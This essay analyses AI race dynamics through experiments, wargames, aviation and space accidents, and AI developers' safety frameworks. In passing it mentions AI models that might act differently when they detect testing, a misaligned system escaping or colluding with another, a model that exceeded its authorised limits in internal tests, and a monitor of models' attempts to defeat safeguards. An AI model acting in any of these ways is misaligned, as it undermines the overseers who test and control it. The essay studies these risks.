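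Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people in both groups made unsafe choices 56% of the time. In a 10% group they added later, the figure was 64%. That difference is about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. It is also small given that two players who are always unsafe can expect 61 points each at 10% and only 7 at 90%. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by which of six coin-flip gambles each person picked before the race, to predict how often that person was unsafe, but it didn't.

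They then looked for other patterns in the data. The next table converts the estimates from one of their statistical models into probabilities. It starts with a player who has a 50% chance of making an unsafe choice and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | New chance of an unsafe choice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was unsafe instead of safe | 70% | Yes |
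| The player's first move was unsafe instead of safe | 55% | Borderline |
| The player's own last move was unsafe instead of safe | 50% | No |
| The player picked a gamble one level riskier | 49% | No |
| The player is one step further behind | 48% | No |
| The maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | 45% | No |

The rival's last move is the best predictor of a player's next move. People also tend to copy each other in other repeated games where both would gain from cooperating, which makes the result easier to believe. The result depends somewhat on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. In that analysis, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the comparable model without pair baselines, and it narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). This may be too strict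 a test, because two players who copy each other end up with similar habits, and the baseline absorbs some of that similarity.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being behind predicts more unsafe choices only in a more detailed statistical model, and mainly when both players were safe in the previous round. In that case, being one step further behind raises a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to 57%, with a *p*-value of 0.048. If the model leaves out the player's first move, the *p*-value rises to 0.113. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates are reversed, and players who are ahead are slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han are right that the rival's last move and, in that one model, the player's position predicted unsafe choices better than risk preference did. But only the finding about the rival's last move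 is robust, and even the detailed model explains very little of the variation in people's choices.

### How language models played

Developers may increasingly leave research decisions to AI, so how language models behave in a race also matters. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices were unsafe, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure was 56% for people and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

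The models also responded differently to risk. The table shows the share of unsafe choices for five of the models, counted over whole races, and for people, counted from the second round onwards.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
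| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was 10% and the safe one when it was 90%. This policy also earns players the most if both always make the same choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people in that its rival's last move best predicted its next one. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but hardly responded to its rival's last move.

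People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of all the races into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among people. Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two patterns, both of which began with a safe move from each side.

A sentence in the prompt could affect a model's choices more than the rules did. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-nano had one of the largest increases, although raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% had barely affected it.

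They also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a risk-loving executive the order reversed, but probably because unsafe moves put a player in front.

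These results may be weak evidence of how the most capable AI would behave. Five of the seven models come from their companies' smaller and cheaper lines, and it isn't clear how well any of the seven understood the game. Pham and colleagues' main test of understanding used a different and much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the players' new positions correctly only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better, but a model can make a sensible-looking move without understanding the race.

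### Rivals who survive but cannot learn

In both experiments, a setback affects only the winner, or both players if they tie. A player who comes second keeps all its points, so by design it survives its rival's failure. Every race with a single winner therefore meets the first condition of a second chance. People still chose to skip safety more than half the time.

The rule may even encourage a player who is behind to be careless. Someone too far back to catch up risks nothing by being unsafe and earns 1.4 more points per round. Such a player could choose to be unsafe for the points, without fear of falling behind. A real developer in second or third place can still cause a disaster, so the game may exaggerate how careless real laggards would be.

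In these experiments, however, the setback comes after the last round, and the loser doesn't inherit the prize. No player sees a rival fail and then plays again. The experiments are therefore evidence about how B behaves while A is still racing, but not about whether B would learn from A's failure.

A better test would let the survivor keep competing for the prize after the rival fails. Some survivors would learn only that their rival had failed, and others would also learn which choice had caused the failure and whether they had made the same one. Researchers could then measure how much each kind of information changed the survivors' behaviour. They could also check whether people took more risks in the first race because they knew a second might follow. Fernández Domingos and Han make useful suggestions for future experiments on transparency, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns,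 but they don't mention learning from a rival's failure.

The stakes were also tiny, with a prize of £2 for a session of about 20 minutes, so players had little to lose from a setback. The participants were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, rather than people who run AI laboratories. They couldn't talk to each other or make agreements, and no regulator oversaw them. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the results, because a real developer has far more to gain from winning and far more to lose from a disaster. The tendency to copy a rival is probably the finding that applies best to real developers, since it also appears in many other games. If it does apply, competitors could copy a company's visible caution or its carelessness.

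### Wargames

Wargames last longer and let players negotiate, spy on and threaten each other. In Intelligence Rising, participants play the governments of the United States and China and some of their technology companies as they compete to build "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence is what the three lead facilitators remembered when an expert interviewed them. The paper reports that some things happened "often" without giving a number, and some of the patterns may come from the way the game works. I would treat the findings as a list of things that could happen in a race, with only a rough idea of how likely each one is.

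Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, as the hopeful argument requires. But the company teams tended to stress safety when talking to governments while giving it low priority internally. Theft of AI models or secret algorithms was one of the most common events.

The losing side also often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This is a problem for the idea of a second chance, which assumes that B will wait to see how A's system turns out. A government that expects to lose everything when its rival deploys may attack before there is any failure to learn from. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate, but teams struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other, even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games made them significantly more worried about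 a direct military conflict over AI.

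## What other industries learned from the first failure

In the laboratory races, nobody got to play again after watching a rival fail. Companies in other industries have often had that chance. Of two failures from the early jet and space ages, investigators published almost everything about one, and a government hid the other for 25 years.

### The Comet

The British manufacturer de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952, more than six years before Boeing's 707 carried its first passengers. The Comet cruised about twice as high as other airliners, where the air is much thinner, so its cabin had to withstand about 50% more pressure than usual.

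In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and an Indian inquiry blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of it. On 10 January 1954 another broke up in good weather near the island of Elba, killing all 35 on board. The airline BOAC suspended its Comet passenger flights and set up a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on whether aircraft were safe to fly. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. It also considered metal fatigue, in which repeated loads gradually crack a part that could easily bear any one of them. Its concern was fatigue in the wings, because de Havilland had already pressurised a test cabin about 18,000 times, which seemed to rule out fatigue in the cabin.

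The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how de Havilland and BOAC then modified the aircraft to deal with "every possibility that imagination has suggested", as the Board's chairman put it. The minister's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found the cause but saw no reason for special restrictions. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March, and sixteen days later one broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

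This time the government gave the whole problem to its own research laboratory at Farnborough. Engineers put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin until the pressure matched that of a normal flight, then released it. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failure would tear the cabin without blowing it to pieces. De Havilland had expected a cabin to last for 10,000 flights. The test cabin split at the corner of an escape hatch after about 3,060, counting both real and simulated flights. Wreckage from the seabed near Elba then showed fatigue at the corner of a window in the roof. The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

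The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains in *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* why de Havilland's own fatigue test was badly misleading. Before the test, de Havilland had pumped the same cabin up to twice its normal pressure to prove that it was strong enough. The overload changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The cabin then survived 16,000 cycles, but no Comet in service had received the same treatment, so the extra precaution had hidden the danger to those planes.

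The court of inquiry didn't blame de Havilland, which had followed good engineering practice for the time and had tested the cabin's strength well beyond the legal minimum. The Comet is therefore a poor example of a race making a company careless. The decision to fly again without knowing the cause is a better candidate, although the airline, the Board and the minister all supported it, and nobody at the inquiry suggested that anyone had deliberately taken unnecessary risks.

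### What Boeing and Douglas did with the lesson

Competitors could easily find out what had gone wrong with the Comet. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, de Havilland published the design lessons in its own magazine and discussed them with organisations abroad. From July 1956, British rules also required manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete cabin that had not already been through a strength test.

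The Comet was a "safe-life" design, meaning its designers calculated how long each critical part would last without serious cracks. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) credits the Comet accidents with fundamentally changing how manufacturers designed airliners. In the late 1950s they adopted "fail-safe" design, in which an aircraft can survive a sizeable crack or the failure of one part long enough for someone to notice the damage. Fail-safe design doesn't require engineers to predict where every crack will start, which de Havilland had been unable to do.

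Boeing used fail-safe design for the 707. In the mid-1950s it filmed tests in which heavy blades fell on pressurised sections of fuselage. One early design failed catastrophically, but after Boeing added straps to stop tears from spreading, the blades went through without destroying the structure. The archive Periscope Film says the tests were meant to prevent accidents like the Comet's. Aerossurance describes the film as marketing material, so Boeing apparently thought airlines would pay for this kind of safety.

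Lessons from the Comet can't explain all of Boeing's design, however. According to the magazine Air & Space, Boeing completed its jet prototype in May 1954, about a month before the Comet cabin failed in the tank. Boeing had built its first jet transport without knowing why Comets were breaking up, and could use the answer only when it designed the production version. Douglas, the other big American manufacturer, committed to the DC-8 in 1955, after the inquiry had reported.

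The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in 1958 and made the first scheduled transatlantic jet flight on 4 October. The 707 made its first scheduled crossing 22 days later, so de Havilland had lost nearly all of its lead of more than six years. It built 114 Comets of all types, while Boeing built about 1,000 aircraft of the 707 family and Douglas built 556 DC-8s. The American jets were also much bigger, so de Havilland might have lost most of the market without any crashes. But it didn't keep the prize after its failure, and in the modified Armstrong model, the first mover had the strongest reason to be careful when failing meant losing the prize.

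Boeing did not apply the lesson everywhere. The US Air Force had accepted its B-47 bomber, which dated from the 1940s, after testing how much load it could bear once but not how it would stand up to repeated loads. In March and April 1958, four B-47s crashed because of fatigue, two of them on the same day. More than 1,600 aircraft needed inspection and repair. Boeing had been testing airliner panels by dropping blades on them while it was still building bombers that nobody had properly tested for fatigue. A developer in B's position could make the same mistake by using A's accident to improve its next model while leaving the current one on sale.

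The lesson was also incomplete. In 1977 a 707 that regulators had certified as fail-safe lost part of its tail to fatigue and crashed. *Forty Years of Structural Durability and Damage Tolerance at Boeing Commercial Airplanes* (Chisholm, Rufin and colleagues at Boeing, 2016) says the accident exposed a weakness in maintenance based only on fail-safe design, which didn't specify where to look for cracks or how often. New rules followed in 1978. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage in flight after many small cracks had developed close together, which the standard analysis hadn't allowed for. Aviation has become very safe partly because the industry had accidents like these and survived them.

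### Two fires in oxygen

Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died on 23 March 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, less than three weeks before Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. The Soviet government kept his death secret. In *Uncovering Soviet Disasters*, Oberg (1988) cites a top-secret order from the defence minister to look after Bondarenko's family, and says that no Soviet book or magazine mentioned him until 1986.

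The West did hear rumours of dead cosmonauts. *The Bondarenko/Apollo I Connection* (We Love Garrett Reisman, 2008) quotes a passage from Oberg's book which says that lists of dozens of names circulated in the press for years and that Moscow denied them all. But the rumours were about deaths on secret space missions, and Bondarenko had died on the ground, so even an American engineer who believed all of them would have learned nothing about fires in oxygen.

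On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died during a rehearsal for the launch of Apollo 1. Their cabin contained pure oxygen at above atmospheric pressure, and according to Scientific American's *Apollo 1*, flames filled it within ten seconds. The astronauts might have lived if the Soviet Union had told the world about Bondarenko. In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, Charles describes a hopeful scenario in which NASA chose a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen for the spacecraft, or at least avoided the leak test that pressurised the cabin.

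Americans had already published warnings about the danger of oxygen, though, so NASA did not need to learn of it from the Soviet Union. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* recounts these warnings. According to one survey of the research, fabrics and most synthetic materials would burn violently in the spacecraft's atmosphere, and even supposedly flameproof materials would burn. In 1964 Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, which was building the spacecraft, wrote in a professional journal that pure oxygen was a fire hazard even at a third of normal atmospheric pressure. The people responsible for Apollo 1 went ahead even though they had access to the relevant science.

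Disclosure probably wouldn't have been enough to prevent the fire. It could still have helped, because a man burned to death is harder to ignore than a journal article, and someone at NASA who was already worried could have cited the case to win an argument. But its effect would have depended on how NASA treated one more warning, and its response to the earlier ones isn't encouraging.

NASA learned much more from its own disaster. It changed the atmosphere used on the launch pad, removed flammable materials and fitted a hatch that opened quickly. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of flight crews, later said that the investigation "uncovered a whole barrel of snakes" and that NASA might never have reached the Moon without it, according to Invention & Technology's *Fire in the Cockpit!*

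These improvements didn't depend on knowing exactly where the fire began. *Scientific American* puts the spark at a wire above a pipe from the urine collection system, while *Will there be warning shots?* puts it near a leaking coolant pipe. The fire would have been far less deadly in ordinary air and with a door the crew could open.

### Do competitors usually learn?

Studies of whole industries are a better guide to how often companies learn from each other than famous cases are, because people tend to remember accidents that have a clear lesson.

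Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They measured learning as a fall in an airline's rate of accidents and incidents, after allowing for other influences. Airlines generally learned more when their earlier errors had varied causes, apparently because this made it harder to settle for a simple explanation such as blaming the pilot. Mainly specialist airlines benefited in this way. Generalist airlines learned instead from the experience of others and from general improvements in technology. The comparison is loose, but the leading AI companies look more like the generalists because each sells one broad product to many kinds of customers.

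*Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) found evidence that other banks' troubles helped American commercial banks survive, whether the others failed or only came close. The near-failures are probably more relevant here. When a bank collapses, its competitors can take its customers, which could help them survive even if they learn nothing. A bank that recovers keeps most of its customers, so any benefit to its competitors is more likely to come from learning.

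*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how much organisations learned from successful and failed orbital rocket launches. They learned more from failures, and those lessons faded more slowly. The size of the failure also affected how much they learned. This fits the history of Apollo, in which a fatal fire led to changes that published warnings had not brought about.

All three studies support the hopeful argument to some extent. Organisations learn from failure, and some learn from other organisations' failures. But the studies measured learning as better odds over many flights, launches or years in business, and an industry can improve its odds while continuing to have accidents. That isn't good enough for B if its next accident could be unrecoverable. There may also be only a few AGI failures to learn from, whereas the rocket industry has had hundreds.

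### Competition and the quality of the first attempt

The competition that gives others a chance to learn may also make the first attempt worse. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* provides good evidence of this from structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Because the archive includes objective measures of quality, such as how well the proposed structure fits the experimental data, rushed work is easier to detect than in most other fields.

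Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure was likely to be from what scientists knew before they started, and measured competition by the number of teams working on the same structure. The most promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but did poorer work. Important molecules might simply be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The pattern was weaker among these scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their work on the promising structures should have been just as poor.

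Another team can redo a poor structure, but the rework is expensive. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. In the terms used earlier, competition raised *m*, the chance that the first team did a bad job, but *x* stayed low because others could repair the damage. AI developers would face the same pressure to rush, with much less assurance that a later team could fix the result.

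### Lessons that nobody acted on

Organisations can also repeat accidents when they already have information about the danger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines a series of disasters and argues that people usually knew about the danger beforehand and didn't act, for social, political or economic reasons. NASA had learned a lot from Apollo 1, but nineteen years later, in 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. Some people at NASA and its contractors had known that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but the knowledge was scattered among many teams. In the 1980s, operators and regulators were overconfident in the design of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, so they repeatedly discounted reports that it was injuring patients.

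The most relevant example for a commercial race is Boeing's 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new flight-control system. Boeing told regulators that the system had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. Boeing had relied on evidence from a different aircraft, much as de Havilland had relied on tests of an unrepresentative cabin for its Comet more than 60 years before. The FAA's account of the Comet draws the lesson that a test specimen must represent the aircraft people will fly.

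Kroll and colleagues are impatient with worries about existential risk from AI, which they think distract from how accidents really happen. They also reject the idea that AI is too novel for ordinary safety methods. They think the important causes of an AI accident are often a rushed schedule, a bonus scheme or a manager who doesn't want to hear bad news, and investigators can find these without understanding how the model works internally. This usefully corrects the claim that AI failures are too poorly understood for anyone to learn from them. But it makes the fourth condition of a second chance look harder to meet, because an organisation can read an excellent accident report and still keep its rushed schedule.

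### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Comet met all four conditions. The industry survived, everyone heard about the crashes, engineers found the cause, and competitors had time and commercial reasons to act. An AGI failure would differ from the Comet's on all four.

A Comet could kill the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, but it couldn't attack Boeing's factory. The damage had a limit that didn't depend on anyone's skill or luck, whereas the limit with a misaligned AGI would depend on how well people and other AIs fought back.

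An AI failure could also stay secret more easily than an airliner crash. When an airliner falls into the Mediterranean, witnesses and the passengers' relatives know about it, and a foreign government may start asking questions the same day. A serious fault in a model that its developer uses only in-house is more like Bondarenko's fire. Outsiders might hear vague rumours, or nothing, unless the developer chose to speak or the law required it to.

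Engineers could trace the cause because metal fatigue develops in much the same way in a tank as in the air. An AI model, unlike a cabin, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Fatigue also struck aircraft at different times, depending on how often each had flown, so failures in the heavily used ones gave warning about the rest. Copies of an AI model all have the same fault from the day of release, and they could all misbehave in the same week. But a developer can replace every copy almost at once, provided it still controls them, whereas the B-47 repairs took over a year.

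Time may be the biggest practical difference. The next table shows how long each step took, counting from the crash near Elba.

| Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|
| Comets return to service with the cause unknown | 10 weeks |
| A cabin fails in the water tank | 24 weeks |
| The inquiry reports | 13 months |
| British rules require a better fatigue test | 2½ years |
| The 707 enters service | 4¾ years |

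Boeing had more than four years between the discovery of what caused the Comet's failure and its own first paying passengers, while the leading AI model has typically stayed in front for about seven weeks. A well-equipped investigation can be quick. Once Farnborough took over, it reproduced the failure in only 11 weeks, but even that would be too slow if B released its next model on schedule. The first attempt to fix the Comet was also quick, but it was expensive and wrong, despite getting every approval it needed.

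AI failures so far, however, have also been bounded, in that people could switch off the systems involved and investigate afterwards. Many had ordinary causes, such as a system having access it shouldn't have had. As long as this remains true, AI developers are in much the same position as aircraft manufacturers, and a good accident report from developer A could help developer B avoid the same mistake.

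The reply is right about present systems, and it gives developers a strong reason to investigate accidents thoroughly while they are still small. It is weaker as a prediction, because we would expect a run of bounded failures whether AI failures will always be bounded or systems just aren't yet capable enough to cause unbounded ones. De Havilland had 16,000 successful cycles on a cabin that didn't represent the aircraft people flew in. A long record of containing weaker AI could similarly mislead developers if the next system differs in the respect that matters.

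## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Most of the game theory suggests that a close race reduces safety margins, but AI companies' actual behavior has been more mixed. OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time sharply by 2025, but in 2026 it held back a model it could have sold.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and other companies hurried to respond. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine the next day. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope. Bing Chat insulted some early users and told a journalist that it loved him, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. The harm was slight and easy to correct. Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly tested for six months, but that testing didn't prevent problems in the product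 Microsoft hurriedly built on it.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to a summary by Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. OpenAI was hoping to release its o3 model the following week. In the Financial Times text reposted by Goldbach (2025), people familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures" from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. One person complained that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster".

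The drop from six months to one week, about 96%, probably exaggerates the change because it compares the time allowed for GPT-4 with the shortest time any tester had for a later model. The many articles about the cut all repeat one newspaper's report, so they don't confirm each other, though that report had eight sources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI, provides some separate support. It said it had "relatively little time" and that its tests were shorter than those it had run on o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

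The dispute also concerned the quality of the tests. A thorough test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may include fine-tuning, which is extra training to bring out abilities that a determined criminal might find. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI also tested unfinished versions of its models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI replied that these versions were nearly identical to the ones it released.

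OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made testing faster. It gave its reasons in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* on 15 April, four days after the newspaper report. New reasoning methods, it said, let its researchers improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed to test them more often. It planned to run automated tests on every model the framework covered and to add slower "deep dives" by experts when they seemed necessary.

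This is a reasonable defence of some of the cut. A company can run thousands of automated questions overnight and repeat them for every new version. But a laboratory study of whether novices do better with a model's help still takes weeks, and an expert looking for a danger that nobody has thought of may need even longer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits outside testing to models that warrant it, and then only "when available and feasible". That condition rules out a six-week test if the company plans to release the model in one week.

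Developers have sometimes released a model before publishing its safety documentation. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the tests until people are already using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

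Releases have also come closer together. In August 2026 OpenAI had not yet released its first Astra model. By November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, having held back GPT-6.1. Suppose one company releases a single model a year and tests it for six months, while another releases six and tests each for a week. The second company spends six weeks a year on testing, compared with 26 at the first. It may still learn enough if each model is only a small step from the last, but it has much less time for slow tests.

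### Precautions that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also explained what the company might do if a rival were less careful. The framework covers severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could open up an unprecedented kind of route. OpenAI promised not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, and to have safeguards in place for a Critical model even while developing it.

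If another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, however, OpenAI could lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and it set further conditions:

- Lowering the requirements must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- OpenAI must announce publicly that it is doing so.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

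OpenAI wrote that it wanted the last condition "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It included the provision because a careless rival could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". For example, if criminals can already get a powerful hacking tool from another company, OpenAI does little good by refusing to help them.

That argument works much better for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who has one hacking assistant may gain little from a second, but a misaligned AGI at A doesn't make a misaligned AGI at B harmless. B's system could escape separately or join A's system in its attempt. The provision doesn't distinguish between misuse and loss of control. It applies to AI that speeds up AI research as well as to biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. To avoid treating the two risks alike, OpenAI would have to rely on its condition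 about overall risk, and it would be judging that risk itself.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% without breaking that condition, though it might break the one about overall risk. Two companies with this rule couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay above the other. A developer without such a rule would set the lowest standard, and the companies with one could then lower their standards closer to it.

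The hopeful argument about second chances depends on B becoming more careful after seeing A behave carelessly, but the provision permits B to become less careful. However, a careless release can trigger the provision without causing an accident. If A's release had already caused a disaster, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that relaxing its own safeguards added no meaningful risk.

A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without a formal change to its requirements. When an internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. It isn't clear that OpenAI has to announce this judgement publicly. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The changes it announced later that year made its requirements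 stricter.

Anthropic made its precautions depend on the race in a different way. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has much the same purpose as OpenAI's framework, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Pausing now depends on Anthropic having a significant lead. A serious argument for this condition is that if a careful company pauses when it is level with careless ones, the careless ones move ahead and the world may be no safer.

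But in a close race, perhaps no company has a significant lead. If every company adopted the same condition, none would have to pause when they were level, even if all would prefer to pause together. This is the coordination problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that can't see its rivals' unreleased models can also always tell itself that they are close.

Anthropic has since delayed training by six weeks without a large lead, which is more cautious than this condition might suggest. It said it decided on the delay independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But a six-week delay doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a much longer one, for which the missing promise would matter most.

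### Caution that cost something

The best evidence against a simple race to the bottom is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back and said that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Giving up a product that is ready to sell is expensive, so this is better evidence than a promise.

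But the delay may have cost OpenAI fairly little, because it had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market in November. If the newer model served the same customers, OpenAI lost a month or two of sales rather than a whole generation's. A month or two is still a real safety margin in an industry where the leading model typically stays on top for seven weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell, though, how much of the delay was spent fixing the problem and how much on work that OpenAI would have done anyway.

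OpenAI also spent computing power on safety. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that monitors the company's models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving its work to more secure environments.

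In its 2025 framework, OpenAI made a more specific promise to "halt further development" of any model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A model has Critical capability if it can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The promise was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level of capability in Astra.

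OpenAI continued some Astra training under new security controls, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Whether this kept the promise depends on whether the new controls met the standard the framework required. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning that update. OpenAI may have developed the capability before it had the rules to govern it, which is a bad sign even if the company responded responsibly once it noticed.

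OpenAI then restricted access to Astra's most capable cyber features, and Meta delayed one of its own models over safety. Restricting access appeals to a company under pressure because the company can still sell most of a product while keeping the most dangerous part away from most customers. It does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company, where staff have fuller access.

Developers were taking some costly precautions before the incidents of 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That same year, testers complained that they had only days to test OpenAI's models. So a company can spend less time looking for dangers while doing more about the ones it finds.

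Companies have also copied each other's safety practices. OpenAI said its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's safety framework had helped it decide which dangers to track. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. This fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, though a company gives up much less by copying a type of report than by copying a delay. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differed in which risks they covered and in what the companies would do when a model became dangerous. They also found little evidence about how well the practices work.

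OpenAI has complained that caution puts it at a disadvantage. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cited its September pause in training as an example. InfoCom adds that OpenAI had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The company has an interest in describing its conduct as a sacrifice, especially while arguing for common standards. But the complaint is plausible, and it is evidence both that competition discourages caution and that a developer can be cautious anyway, since OpenAI paused despite the pressure.

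### What the experts expect

Bengio and colleagues also think competition can weaken precautions. They add that much of the harm from a bad release may fall on people who are neither the developer's customers nor its shareholders, so the developer has less reason to prevent it. Governments may face similar pressure if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions. Bengio and colleagues describe these incentives but don't measure how far companies have given in to them.

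In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how much harm they expected from 24 risks between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or countries race to develop and use AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

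Each expert divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion). They did this once assuming no additional AI safety measures and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table shows the average answers for the four most severe risks.

| Risk | Severity out of 5, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
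|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
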